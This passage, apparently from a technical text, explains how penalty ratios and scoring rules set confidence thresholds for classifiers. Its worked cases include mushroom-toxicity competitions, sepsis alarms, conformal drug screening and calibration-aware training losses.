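RadLE could keep its five levels and its "I don't know" and borrow the rising penalties from London. The designer first chooses the probability at which each level should become worthwhile. With switching points of 50%, 67%, 80% and 90%, the odds are 1, 2, 4 and 9 to 1, and each step up must add that many points to the penalty:

| Level | Points if right | Points if wrong | Best when the chance of being right is |
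|---|---|---|---|
| 0, or "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | below 50% |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 50% to 67% |
| 2 | 2 | −3 | 67% to 80% |
| 3 | 3 | −7 | 80% to 90% |
| 4 | 4 | −16 | above 90% |

The honest radiologist with 50 cases at each of the four probabilities would now expect to score 235 points, and the colleague who claims level 4 every time would expect −150.

This version keeps an advantage RadLE has over the London scheme, because a guess with less than a 50% chance of being right has a lower expected score than an admission of doubt. But a penalty of 16 makes the test much more sensitive to mistakes in its answer key. If the reference diagnosis for one of the 200 cases were wrong, a radiologist who confidently gave the right one would lose 16 points instead of gaining 4, and would need five more correct answers at level 4 to make up the difference.

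## Setting the size of the penalty: poisonous mushrooms, sepsis alarms and drug screening

The rising penalties proposed for RadLE are derived from the probabilities at which each confidence level should become worthwhile. Designers of safety systems more often set a penalty for each kind of mistake first, then use those penalties to work out how confident the system needs to be. FungiCLEF, an annual competition for programs that identify mushrooms from photographs, set a penalty of 100 for calling a poisonous mushroom edible and 1 for calling an edible mushroom poisonous.

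### A hundred to one

The competition introduced these penalties in its second edition, according to *Overview of FungiCLEF 2023* (Picek, Šulc and colleagues, 2023), which gives no reason for choosing 100.

The penalties depend on the type of error, but they also set a confidence requirement. The ratio is 100 to 1, as in the runway example with unequal penalties, so "edible" has the lower expected penalty only when the probability of poison is below 1/101. A program therefore needs to be slightly more than 99% sure before it answers "edible". For a ratio of r to 1, the limit on the probability of poison is 1/(1 + r).

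The limit is a useful check on the ratio. Someone who ate 101 mushrooms that only just met the limit would expect to eat one poisonous one. Most foragers would probably find that far too many, which suggests that 100 to 1 is too low for a program that people use to decide which mushrooms to eat. At 10,000 to 1, the limit would be about 1 in 10,000, but few classifiers give probabilities that are reliable at that level.

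The 2023 edition also had a scoring track for biologists looking for new species. The penalty was 1 for confusing two known species, 0.1 for labelling a known species "unknown", and 10 for giving a known name to a species absent from the training data. Under these penalties, naming a species is never worthwhile if the chance that it is unknown exceeds 1 in 101, the same limit as for poison.

The penalty for abstaining on this track was far too small. A program that answered "unknown" for every photograph would have scored at most 0.1 per observation, where lower is better, while the winning team scored 1.9. The organisers seemingly did not intend to reward a program that identifies nothing, and the 2024 edition had no such track.

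### How the poison cost changed the rankings

Twelve teams took part in 2023, and four submitted models for the final evaluation. The table below shows the main figures for the top three, each averaged per observation. The last column is the sum of the first two.

| Team | Wrong species | Poison cost | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| meng18 | 0.249 | 0.153 | 0.403 |
| stefanwolf | 0.417 | 0.194 | 0.611 |
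| word2vector | 0.380 | 0.268 | 0.648 |

The poison penalty did not change first place, but it moved the team stefanwolf ahead of word2vector into second. Although word2vector named more species correctly, stefanwolf called fewer poisonous mushrooms edible.

The winner called 5.3% of poisonous mushrooms edible and 2.05% of edible ones poisonous. (The overview's discussion swaps these rates in places, but only the order given here reproduces the scores.) The scores also imply that about 2.5% of the mushrooms were poisonous, so the winner called a poisonous mushroom edible about 1.3 times per 1,000 observations. These errors account for nearly nine-tenths of its poison cost.

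The costs had less effect on how teams built their programs. The winner added a term for poisonous species to its training, but Picek and colleagues report that no team optimised its models for all the cost functions.

In 2024 the penalties stayed the same and teams took more notice of them. *Overview of FungiCLEF 2024* (Picek, Šulc and Matas, 2024) reports that a different team won each of the three tracks. Jack Etheredge made the fewest species errors, upupup had the lowest penalty for confusing poisonous and edible mushrooms, and IES had the best combined score, which decided the official ranking.

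The IES team explains its method in Wolf, Thelen and Beyerer, in *Poison-Aware Open-Set Fungi Classification*. The program first ranks the species by confidence. If the highest-ranked poisonous species has at least 1/α of the confidence of the top species, the program answers with the poisonous one. The team tried several values of the factor α:

| Factor α | Wrong species | Poison cost | Combined |
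|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.410 | 0.181 | 0.591 |
| 2 | 0.411 | 0.144 | 0.555 |
| 5 | 0.413 | 0.106 | 0.518 |
| 10 | 0.416 | 0.076 | 0.492 |
| 20 | 0.421 | 0.079 | 0.500 |

With a factor of 10, the program misidentifies 6 more mushrooms per 1,000, but its poison cost falls by 105 per 1,000, which is equivalent to calling roughly one fewer poisonous mushroom edible.

The team found a factor of 10 best in these tests and used 13 in its final entry, well below the 100 one might expect from penalties of 100 to 1. One likely reason is that the method compares single species. If the program gives edible species a combined confidence of 99% but spreads it over many species, the top one may have only 20%, which is just 20 times the confidence of a poisonous species with 1%. The confidences may also be miscalibrated. The team allowed for both problems by choosing the factor from test results instead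 of deriving it from the penalties.

Wolf and colleagues also point out that the poison track treats "unknown" as "edible". A program that answered "unknown" for a poisonous mushroom received a penalty of 100, although a sensible forager would leave the mushroom alone after reading that answer. They therefore made it harder for their program to answer "unknown" when its best guess was a poisonous species.

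The 2024 result depended heavily on the size of the penalties. Wolf and colleagues report a species error of 0.311 and a poison penalty of 0.090 for IES, against 0.244 and 0.163 for Etheredge. If the organisers had set the penalties for both kinds of poison mistake about 8% lower, Etheredge would have won. If they had set them more than about 4.4 times as high, upupup would have won. The organisers' overview gives IES a better combined score (0.362) than the team's own paper does (0.401), so its lead over Etheredge may have been less sensitive to the penalties than these figures suggest. Teams would also have tuned their programs differently for different penalties.

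The next edition dropped the penalty for mistakes about poisonous species. *Overview of FungiCLEF 2025* (Janouskova, Matas and Picek, 2025) describes a competition on rare species in which a program got credit if the right species was among its top five guesses. That suits an expert who wants a shortlist, but it gives no credit for keeping someone from eating a poisonous mushroom.

### Sepsis alarms scored by the hour

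Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Delayed treatment makes it worse, so the value of a correct alarm depends on when it sounds, and a single penalty for each type of mistake cannot account for this. In 2019, PhysioNet, which publishes medical data for researchers, ran a challenge to predict sepsis from hospital records. *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020), the official account of the challenge, describes the organisers' utility function, which scored every hour of every patient's stay.

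For patients who developed sepsis, an alarm earned points from 12 hours before onset to 3 hours after. The organisers' scoring code made the reward largest 6 hours before onset, and from then on it applied a rising penalty for not raising an alarm. For patients who never developed sepsis, the code deducted 0.05 for each hourly alarm and scored each hour without one as 0. The last column shows how likely sepsis must be for an alarm to be worthwhile, if onset would come at that time.

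| Time | Alarm, patient has sepsis | Silence, patient has sepsis | Break-even probability of sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 hours before onset | 0.50 | 0 | 9.1% |
| 6 hours before | 1.00 | 0 | 4.8% |
| At onset | 0.33 | −1.33 | 2.9% |
| 3 hours after | 0 | −2.00 | 2.4% |

These figures are low because the function penalises false alarms very lightly. Sounding an alarm every hour from 12 hours before onset to 3 hours after earns 7.5 points, while sounding none in that period loses 10. The 17.5-point difference equals the penalty for 350 hours of false alarms, so catching one patient's sepsis counts as much as avoiding about two weeks of continuous false alarms for another patient.

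*Improving Early Sepsis Prediction with Multi Modal Learning* (2021) gives three reasons for penalising false alarms. Staff tire of alarms and lose confidence in the program, and patients get antibiotics they do not need. These reasons justify a penalty, but they do not explain why it should be 0.05 rather than 0.01 or 0.5.

### What the sepsis challenge found

Teams trained their programs on 40,336 patients from two hospitals, and the organisers kept back 24,819 patients from a third, according to *Stronger Baseline Models* (2024). The organisers scaled the totals so that a perfect program scored 1 and one that never gave an alarm scored 0. Their later analysis, *Voting of predictive models for clinical outcomes* (2020), reports that 104 teams submitted 853 algorithms.

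The scores were modest. *Exploring a global interpretation mechanism for deep learning networks when predicting sepsis* gives scores of 0.4025 to 0.4260 for the top five entries on data from the two known hospitals. It also reports that another team's program scored 0.522 on the public records but only 0.364 on hidden records from the third hospital. Some of that drop would probably have occurred with any new patients, because a program usually does best on records its developers have worked with. The rest may come from differences between hospitals, such as how often staff order blood tests.

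*Stronger Baseline Models* reports that the organisers found the usual measures of accuracy did not track clinical utility. That supports using a utility function, but it does not show that this one has the right constants, because a function with a different false-alarm penalty would also have diverged from accuracy.

Later developers have had to work out for themselves how to derive a threshold from the constants. *Early prediction of onset of sepsis in Clinical Setting* (2024) reports a utility of 0.494 with an alarm threshold of 0.3, several times higher than any break-even probability in the table. The program's raw scores were probably not calibrated probabilities, although the threshold was also chosen with a second measure, the F1 score, in mind. As with the mushroom factor, the costs alone could not determine the setting.

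The most questionable constant is the penalty for a false alarm. In *Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI*, Gupta, Chauhan and colleagues (2024) argue that frequent false alarms make clinicians respond less, which eventually delays treatment. If they are right, the function should not be read as measuring the full harm of each false alarm, because it applies the same 0.05 penalty to the first of a shift and to the hundredth, which does more harm by making the next real alarm easier to ignore.

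The harm also depends on what staff do with an alarm. *Novel Techniques to Assess Predictive Systems and Reduce Their Alarm Burden* (2021) gives an example in which a loud alarm sounds each time a program predicts a cardiac arrest. Counting each prediction separately gives a rate of 0.33, because the program catches 2 of 6. Weighting the predictions by their usefulness to staff gives a rate of 0.50, because one useful warning and one missed opportunity count equally. Counting only the program's own effects, which leaves out the missed opportunity, gives a rate of 1.00.

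PhysioNet has used very different ratios in its challenges. Its 2015 challenge on false heart-rhythm alarms penalised suppressing a real alarm five times as heavily as letting a false one sound. Researchers still use that score, and *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU* (2026) reports programs scoring about 80% to 85% on it. At that level, letting an alarm sound is worthwhile if the chance that it is real is above about 19%, compared with 2% to 9% in the sepsis table. The two tasks differ, since a heart monitor already sounds constantly, but neither threshold is based on measured harm.

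### Conformal prediction in drug screening

Drug developers use classifiers to decide which compounds to test in the laboratory. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov, July 2026) assigns costs to these decisions for classifiers that abstain using a method called conformal prediction.

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers, built so that the set contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The usual version works as follows:

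1. The engineer sets aside some labelled cases that the classifier has not trained on.
2. Each of them gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label, so a high score means a bad miss.
3. The engineer finds the score that 90% of these cases do not exceed. With 999 cases, it is the 900th smallest.
4. For a new case, the set contains every label whose score would be no higher than that cut-off.

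If the cut-off is 0.6, a label enters the set when the classifier gives it a probability of at least 0.4. A compound with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 gets one label, which the study treats as an answer. A compound with 0.55 and 0.45 gets both labels, so the system abstains and sends it to the laboratory. The 90% rate holds even if the classifier is poor, as long as the new cases come from the same source as the ones set aside. Researchers call this rate "coverage", which differs from the share of cases a system answers.

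However, the rate is an average over all cases, and the rate for a rare category can be much lower. The study's main dataset has 2,039 compounds, of which 23% do not pass from the blood into the brain. With a target of 90%, the sets contained the true label for 98.1% of the compounds that pass but only 64.8% of those that do not. On a dataset of drugs that failed trials because they were toxic, the rate for the toxic ones was 4.2%.

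Compounds that pass are 3.26 times as common as those that don't, so each percentage point their rate rises above 90% lowers the other group's rate by about 3.26 points. The classifier was fairly well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.041. Its worst errors were on ordinary molecules, so a test for novelty might not have caught them. In one test, the method gave a single wrong label to 9 of the 13 non-passing compounds built on a plain benzene ring.

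The remedy is class-conditional calibration, which sets a separate cut-off for each category. It raised the rate for the rare compounds to 90.3% and lowered the rate for the common ones to 89.6%.

### What the mistakes cost

Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov award 1 point for a right answer, deduct 5 for a wrong one and deduct 0.5 for a laboratory test. The break-even confidence between answering and testing is (5 − 0.5)/(1 + 5) = 0.75. They applied this scoring to 1,000 decisions about the rare, non-passing compounds. The last row is not in their study but follows from the same scoring.

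| Policy | Answered | Right when answered | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstain | 100% | 58.4% | −1,496 |
| One cut-off for all compounds | 84% | 58.4% | −1,336.6 |
| A separate cut-off for each category | 87% | 88.8% | +220.4 |
| Test everything | 0% | – | −500 |

Ordinary conformal prediction barely improved on never abstaining, and a laboratory that tested every compound would have lost far less. The classifier was right on 58.4% of the cases it answered, well below the break-even confidence of 75%, so its answers lost points on average. The first row assumes the same accuracy on the cases it had passed to the laboratory, which nobody measured.

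The system with separate cut-offs did better mainly because it labelled more of the rare compounds correctly, by making the rare label easier to assign. The study attributes the improvement to abstaining on the right compounds, but the system abstained on fewer of the rare ones, 130 instead of 160. Suppose "passes" needs a probability of 0.7 to enter the set and "does not pass" needs only 0.15. A compound with a 65% chance of passing then gets the single label "does not pass", although that label is the less likely one. A single label therefore does not always mean high confidence. The separate cut-offs act like an error-type cost, much as unequal costs made the runway classifier output "blocked" when the runway was probably clear.

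The common compounds bear the cost of this, and the utility figures leave them out. With separate cut-offs, the sets had an average of 1.26 labels, up from 1.05. As there are only two labels, at least 26% of all compounds must have had both and gone to the laboratory. (The study says that the overall share of answers barely changed, which does not fit these figures.) Applying the same costs to 1,000 compounds of both kinds gives a different result:

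| Method | Right | Wrong | Tested | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off | 852 | 98 | 50 | +337 |
| Separate cut-offs | 638 | 102 | 260 | −2 |

Both methods make about the same number of errors, because both target 90%, but separate cut-offs require five times as many tests. Separate cut-offs are better overall only if the penalty for a mistake on a rare compound is more than about 11 points while the penalty for a mistake on a common one stays at 5. Such a difference may well be justified in a screen for toxic drugs, but it depends on a judgement about error types, and the study's cost model sets both penalties at 5.

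The study also varied the penalties, from 1 to 50 for a wrong answer and from 0.2 to 2 for a laboratory test. Separate cut-offs beat a single one at every combination, by between 540 and 12,942 points. No positive penalties could have reversed this result, because separate cut-offs gave more right answers, fewer wrong ones and fewer tests on the rare compounds, and those counts stayed fixed as the penalties changed.

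The sweep would have been more useful if it had included the option of testing everything. With a deduction of 0.5 points for each laboratory test, the utility of separate cut-offs falls below zero once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 7.3 points, and testing everything is better once it exceeds about 12.4. At a penalty of 50 points, the break-even confidence is 97%, and a system that took the penalties into account would abstain much more often. A 90% conformal method makes the same decisions whatever the penalties are, because it doesn't use them.

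### Every proper score contains a range of costs

When there are two categories, grading probabilities with the Brier score or log loss still involves an implicit choice about cost ratios. In 1989 the statistician Mark Schervish showed that every proper scoring rule in this setting is a weighted average of the losses that users with different cost ratios would incur if they acted on the forecast.

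To see how, suppose a user takes a precaution, such as throwing a mushroom away, whenever the stated probability of poison is above t. This is the right threshold for someone to whom a missed poisoning costs 1 − t and a wasted mushroom costs t. At 100 to 1, t is 1/101. If the forecast is p, the user's loss is:

- 1 − t if the mushroom is poisonous and p is below t
- t if it is edible and p is above t
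- 0 otherwise.

A scoring rule adds up these losses over all users, with a weight w(t) on each threshold. If the mushroom is poisonous, only users with thresholds above p incur a loss, so the total is the integral of w(t)(1 − t) from p to 1. A constant weight of 2 gives (1 − p)², which is the Brier score, and a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)) gives −log p, which is log loss.

The Brier score therefore weights all thresholds from 0 to 1 evenly. Only 2% of those thresholds suit users for whom one mistake is at least 100 times as bad as the other, while a third suit users for whom neither mistake is more than twice as bad as the other. Log loss instead gives equal weight to each tenfold range of cost ratios, so ratios from 100 to 1,000 count as much as ratios from 10 to 100. It gives the mushroom threshold of 1/101 about 25 times the weight it gives a threshold of 0.5.

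If one program reports a 0.5% chance of poison when the true chance is 2%, and another reports 51.5% when the true chance is 50%, the Brier score penalises both errors equally, because each is off by 1.5 percentage points. Log loss penalises the first nearly 30 times as heavily. The first error also matters more to a forager using the 100 to 1 ratio, because it leads them to eat a mushroom they should throw away, while the second doesn't change their decision.

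Putting all the weight on one threshold reproduces the plain cost table. That rule is proper but not strictly proper, because it scores only whether the forecast was on the right side of 1/101.

### Winkler's asymmetric rules

Log loss penalises calling an edible mushroom poisonous as heavily as an equally confident mistake in the other direction, even though one wastes a mushroom and the other could poison someone. In 1994 Robert Winkler, who studied decision-making at Duke University, published a family of proper scoring rules that can be asymmetric.

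The designer picks a baseline probability, c, and the rule measures how much better the forecast did than a report of c. In the version based on the Brier score, the score is

(Brier score of c − Brier score of the report) / D

where D is c² for reports below the baseline and (1 − c)² for reports above it. Higher is better. A report of c always scores 0, and a forecaster who is certain and right scores 1 in either direction. The table uses a baseline of 2%.

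| Reported chance of poison | Score if poisonous | Score if edible |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −99 | 1 |
| 1% | −49.25 | 0.75 |
| 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.74 | −0.26 |
| 100% | 1 | −1.04 |

A program loses 99 points if it reports with certainty that a poisonous mushroom is edible, and about 1 point if it reports with certainty that an edible mushroom is poisonous. This ratio is close to FungiCLEF's, but here the penalty also grows with confidence, unlike FungiCLEF's. Reporting the true probability still gives the best expected score. If a mushroom has a 1% chance of being poisonous, reporting 1% scores 0.25 on average, while reporting either 0% or 2% scores 0.

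In Schervish's terms, the small divisor gives thresholds below 2% about 2,400 times the weight of those above. The designer still chooses which users matter, but the choice is now visible in c. The steepness also makes the score, like log loss, sensitive to labelling errors. One edible mushroom wrongly labelled as poisonous can cancel the credit from 99 correctly labelled ones.

Some other ways of emphasising bad outcomes remove the incentive to report honestly. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, prove that a forecaster who tries to minimise only the worst losses under a proper rule generally does best by misreporting. In their example, log losses below 0.5 do not count and the true probability is 0.8. The best report is about 0.61, where a right answer has a loss of 0.5. Reporting a higher probability would gain nothing if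 the answer is right and would increase the loss if it is wrong. A designer may want such caution in the final decision, but other users can then no longer rely on the reported figure as a probability.

### Why people disagree about the constants

There is no natural unit for comparing a poisoning with a wasted mushroom, or a late sepsis diagnosis with an unnecessary course of antibiotics. Using money would require putting a price on a death. The challenges use points, which avoids setting that price but still requires deciding how much worse one error is than the other.

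The two kinds of mistake often harm different people. A missed case of sepsis harms the patient. False alarms affect nurses, other patients whose real alarms get a slower response, and anyone who later catches an antibiotic-resistant infection. A hospital that fears lawsuits may prefer a ratio between the two penalties that its nurses would reject, even though neither has miscalculated.

The same error can also do more harm to one user of a program than to another. Someone gathering mushrooms for dinner needs a much higher ratio than a biologist who wants the species name and will not eat the specimen. FungiTastic, a later benchmark built on similar data, includes *Cost-sensitive Classification*, which lets users set their own penalties for specific errors. Meeting different users' needs is easiest when the program reports calibrated probabilities, because each user can then choose a threshold,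 whereas a program that reports only "edible" has already applied one chosen by someone else.

### Asking, sweeping, or fixing a risk

The most direct way to set the penalty is to ask the people affected. A designer could ask an intensive-care doctor how many unnecessary calls they would accept to catch one case of sepsis in time. An answer of 20 implies that the doctor wants a call whenever the probability of sepsis is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. The designer should then ask whether the doctor wants a call about a patient with a 5% chance of sepsis. If the doctor says no, the two answers conflict, and the designer should use neither in a scoring rule until the doctor has reconsidered. Even consistent answers will differ between doctors, nurses and patients, so the designer should usually report the result as a range.

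When the cost ratio is known only as a range, testing values across that range shows whether the uncertainty matters. In *Addressing misclassification costs in machine learning through asymmetric loss functions*, Barnes and Henn (2023) did this at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for programs that look for defects in microchip patterns. Missing a defect costs more than a false report, but manufacturers do not publish the figures, so Barnes and Henn varied the cost ratio over several orders of magnitude and the decision threshold from 0.01 to 0.99. They used public image data as a stand-in for industrial images.

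No training method was best in every case. One asymmetric training loss had the lowest total cost at a threshold of 0.5 when the ratio was 16 or more. Another reduced the cost at thresholds between 0.1 and 0.5 when the ratio was above 128. For ratios above 64 and thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5, asymmetric losses reduced the total cost by 15% to 40% compared with a standard weighted loss.

A manufacturer that knows only that its ratio is above 16 can use such a map without choosing an exact value. The thresholds complicate the comparison, though. With calibrated probabilities, a ratio of 128 calls for a threshold of 1/129, which is below the lowest one in the sweep. Building costs into training shifts a network's probabilities, so part of the advantage at a fixed threshold may come from a better match between the network and that threshold. The advantage might shrink if each network had its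 own threshold.

Sweeps work best when they include every option the user has, as the drug-screening example shows, and when the range is based on evidence. If the people interviewed put the ratio for sepsis between 20 and 200, the designer only needs to test programs at thresholds from 0.5% to 4.8%. If the same program performs best across that range, the disagreement does not affect the choice. If the best program changes at a ratio of 60, people still need to settle whether the ratio is above or below 60.

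The remaining approach is to fix a tolerated risk, as aviation regulators do with their ceiling on misleading positions. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) develops a version for individual decisions. The user names an acceptable chance of failure, say 1%, and the system builds prediction sets that contain the truth 99% of the time. It then chooses the action whose worst outcome within the set is least bad. The forager can eat the mushroom if every species in the set is edible, but throws it away if any of them is poisonous, however unlikely that species is.

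Kiyani and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal for someone who wants the best result they can guarantee at the chosen rate. The user still has to judge how bad each error is, because the method uses a utility for each combination of action and outcome to decide which labels belong in the set. The user also has to choose the 1%.

The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so it has the same weakness as in drug screening. If 2.5% of mushrooms are poisonous, a system that fails on 1% of all mushrooms could fail on 40% of the poisonous ones. A forager would need the 1% limit to hold for poisonous mushrooms separately, and the designer would need enough verified photographs of them to set it.

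## Training image classifiers to avoid confident mistakes

A cost table determines how a program uses its probabilities but doesn't make them accurate. Image classifiers often become overconfident during training, so several research groups have changed the training loss, the figure that training is meant to reduce. Most of their designs build on log loss. Its penalty for an error grows without limit as the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer approaches certainty, yet networks trained on it can still be badly overconfident.

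### Why log loss does not prevent overconfidence

A network that minimised log loss over every image it would ever be given would output true probabilities, but training minimises the average loss over a finite set of labelled images. Cui, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning*, point out that if every training image is different and the network is flexible enough, it gets the lowest training loss by giving 100% to each image's label. The training set doesn't contain the same foggy photograph labelled "truck" eight times and "clear" twice, so the network can fit each label exactly without learning that such images are uncertain.

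A network calculates a raw score for each category, and its confidence depends on the gap between the scores. With two categories, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)). Once the network gets every training image right, doubling all its scores reduces the training loss without changing any answer. Suppose it is right on 90% of new images and always has the same gap:

| Gap between scores | Confidence | Log loss on training images | Log loss on new images |
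|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.127 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | 0.80 |

Training favours the bottom row, although it gives the worst results on new images. The heavy penalty for confident errors has no effect here because the network makes no errors on the training images.

Chuan Guo and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2017 with *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Later researchers cite it for finding that modern networks are systematically overconfident and for temperature scaling, which corrects this after training.

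Log loss can still leave a network poorly calibrated. In *Socrates Loss*, Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues (2026) trained a VGG-16 network with log loss on the 100 categories of CIFAR-100. It classified 72% of test images correctly, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 13 percentage points. With the same loss, the ECE was only 1.6 points on photographs of house numbers.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) tested networks on ImageNet and found that current ones tend to be underconfident on images like those they trained on. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of images with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while a Vision Transformer was right on 81.8% with an ECE of 0.038. A penalty that lowers confidence would worsen the calibration of an underconfident network, so engineers need to check whether a network is overconfident or underconfident before adding one.

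### The Fragility Index

Cui and colleagues propose a measure of confident misjudgement called the Fragility Index. For two categories, it compares every positive case, such as a patient with a disease, with every negative one. If p is the stated probability of disease, the ranking error for a pair is

ε = p(negative case) − p(positive case).

A value above zero means that the classifier ranked the healthy patient as more likely to be ill. The usual measure of ranking, the AUC (area under the curve), is the share of pairs in the right order, and it ignores the size of the errors. The Fragility Index, in its usual form, is the smallest positive k for which

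k × ln(average of e^(ε/k)) ≤ 0.

The exponential gives large errors much more weight than small ones. A high k also means the average ranking error could rise quickly if the mix of cases shifted towards the badly ranked pairs.

Cui and colleagues illustrate it with two classifiers and four patients:

| Classifier | Ill patients | Healthy patients | Accuracy | AUC | Fragility Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
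| A | 0.6, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.073 |
| B | 0.6, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.163 |

Classifier A's four ranking errors are −0.7, −0.4, −0.2 and +0.1. With k = 0.073, the +0.1 error contributes e^(0.1/0.073), or about 3.9, and the other three add less than 0.1 in total. The average is therefore about 1, and its logarithm is about 0. Classifier B has a worst error of +0.2 and an index more than twice as high as A's.

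Accuracy and AUC do not distinguish the two classifiers, but log loss does, averaging 0.51 for A and 0.58 for B. The example therefore does not show that a new measure is needed.

The index also misses some confident errors because it uses only differences between probabilities. A program that gave every ill patient a 99% chance of disease and every healthy patient 90% would rank all pairs correctly and have a perfect index of 0, but if half the patients were healthy, half its diagnoses would be confidently wrong.

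Comparing every pair is too slow for training, so Cui and colleagues instead accept an average loss slightly above the minimum and look for the model whose loss would rise least if the data changed. In one version, this means limiting the difference between the weights of any two categories to k. The gap between two scores then cannot exceed k times the length of the image's feature vector, the list of numbers that the last layer works from. If that product is 3, a two-category network's confidence cannot exceed 95.3%.

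They tested this version on nine sets of small medical images from the MedMNIST collection. The baseline was the same ResNet-18 network trained with ordinary log loss, and each figure is the average of ten runs. These are three of the nine sets:

| Images and training | Accuracy | AUC | Log loss | Fragility Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast, ordinary | 83.9% | 0.864 | 0.583 | 0.253 |
| Breast, fragility penalty | 86.4% | 0.878 | 0.366 | 0.184 |
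| Pneumonia, ordinary | 85.9% | 0.956 | 0.626 | 0.134 |
| Pneumonia, fragility penalty | 85.7% | 0.934 | 0.424 | 0.128 |
| Tissue, ordinary | 65.1% | 0.902 | 0.984 | 0.153 |
| Tissue, fragility penalty | 64.4% | 0.901 | 0.987 | 0.151 |

The pneumonia figures show how overconfident a network can be after ordinary training. A program that was right 86% of the time and reported 86% confidence on every image would have a log loss of 0.41. The ordinary network's loss was 0.63, and training with the penalty reduced it to 0.42.

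The index fell on eight of the nine sets and log loss fell on six, but the AUC also fell on eight. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from less extreme probabilities rather than better ranking. Temperature scaling can also make probabilities less extreme, without changing the ranking of two-category cases, but the comparison did not include it. The penalised networks needed 43% more passes through the training data.

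### When fewer confident errors mean worse calibration

A perfectly calibrated classifier still makes some confident errors. Cui and colleagues use simulations with known true probabilities for every case to show when reducing these errors helps calibration and when it harms it.

Reducing overfitting serves both aims. In one simulation, stronger regularisation (a penalty on large weights) lowered a small network's training accuracy from 98.5% to 87.2%. Its test accuracy rose from 71.3% to 72.8%, its typical error in stated probability fell from 0.300 to 0.284, and its Fragility Index fell from 0.203 to 0.197. These gains are small compared with the variation between runs, but all three measures improved.

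The aims conflict when the model is already calibrated. In another simulation, Cui and colleagues took the true probabilities and moved them all towards 50%:

| Distance from 50% kept | Report when the truth is 99% | Fragility Index | Typical error in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 0.146 | 0 |
| 90% | 94% | 0.131 | 0.039 |
| 75% | 87% | 0.109 | 0.097 |
| 50% | 75% | 0.073 | 0.195 |

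Accuracy and AUC stayed the same throughout. Someone choosing by the index alone would pick the last row, although it has the worst probabilities. That classifier's confidence never exceeds 75%, so with a break-even confidence of 90% it would refer every case to a human. A lower index is therefore an improvement only if calibration has not become worse.

### Focal loss and the probability it hides

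Tsung-Yi Lin and colleagues introduced focal loss in 2017 for finding objects in photographs, where easy background can dominate training. As *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (2020) defines it, the loss for a case whose true category has probability p is

−(1 − p)^γ × ln p.

When γ = 0, focal loss is the same as log loss. When γ = 2, a right answer given 90% probability has a loss of 0.001 instead of 0.105, while a wrong answer that leaves the true category with 10% has a loss of 1.87 instead of 2.30. Raising the probability of an answer that is already right barely reduces the loss, so the network's confidence grows more slowly.

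The main risk is that focal loss is not strictly proper. If the true probability is 90% and γ = 2, predicting 90% gives an expected loss of 0.187, but predicting about 69% gives only 0.088. *Supplementary Material of On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* proves that with two categories, the prediction that minimises the loss is underconfident unless the true probabilities are 50% or 100%. With more categories, it is underconfident whenever the top category gets more than 50%, but can be overconfident when the top probability is very low (below about 10% for γ = 2).

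The minimiser still puts the categories in the right order, so engineers can recover the true probabilities. For a reported probability v, they first calculate

h(v) = v / [(1 − v)^γ − γ(1 − v)^(γ−1) × v × ln v].

They then divide each category's h by the sum of h over all categories to get its true probability. If a two-category network with γ = 2 outputs 70% for one category, then h(0.7) is 2.92 and h(0.3) is 0.30, so that category's true probability is 2.92/3.22, or 91%.

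| Report that minimises focal loss (γ = 2) | True probability |
|---|---|
| 60% | 75% |
| 70% | 91% |
| 80% | 98% |
| 90% | 99.7% |

An engineer who applied a 90% threshold to the uncorrected reports would in effect require 99.7% and refer far too many cases. Training on the Entropic Calibration Difference would cause the same kind of distortion, but in this case the correction is known.

The correction assumes that the network minimises the expected loss over the whole population of images, not just the loss on the training set. In a real network, overfitting may raise confidence while focal loss lowers it. If the two effects cancel, the raw confidence scores are about right, and the correction would make them too high. Engineers should therefore check the corrected scores on held-out data, as with any other calibration method.

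### Socrates Loss and its "unknown" category

Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues add an extra category, "unknown", and penalise a network that prefers a wrong category to it. The loss for one image is

−(1 − p)^γ × [t × ln p + β(1 − t) × ln u]

where p is the probability of the true category and u is the probability of "unknown". The target t starts at 1 and moves gradually towards the probability that the network gives the true category. The uncertainty penalty β is the highest probability given to any category except the true one, minus u. If "unknown" is the highest of these, β is 0.

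Their example is a program that labels animals as predators or non-predators. It gives a pink cat a 50% chance of being a predator, which is the right answer. With γ = 2 and t = 0.5, the loss depends on where the other 50% goes:

- With 30% on "non-predator" and 20% on "unknown", β is 0.1 and the loss is 0.107.
- With 20% on "non-predator" and 30% on "unknown", β is 0 and the loss is 0.087.

The difference is larger for a confident error. If the program gives 5% to "predator", 90% to "non-predator" and 5% to "unknown", the loss is 2.50. If it instead gives 5% to "non-predator" and 90% to "unknown", the loss is 1.35. The penalty grows with confidence, but mistaking a predator for a harmless animal is penalised no more heavily than the reverse.

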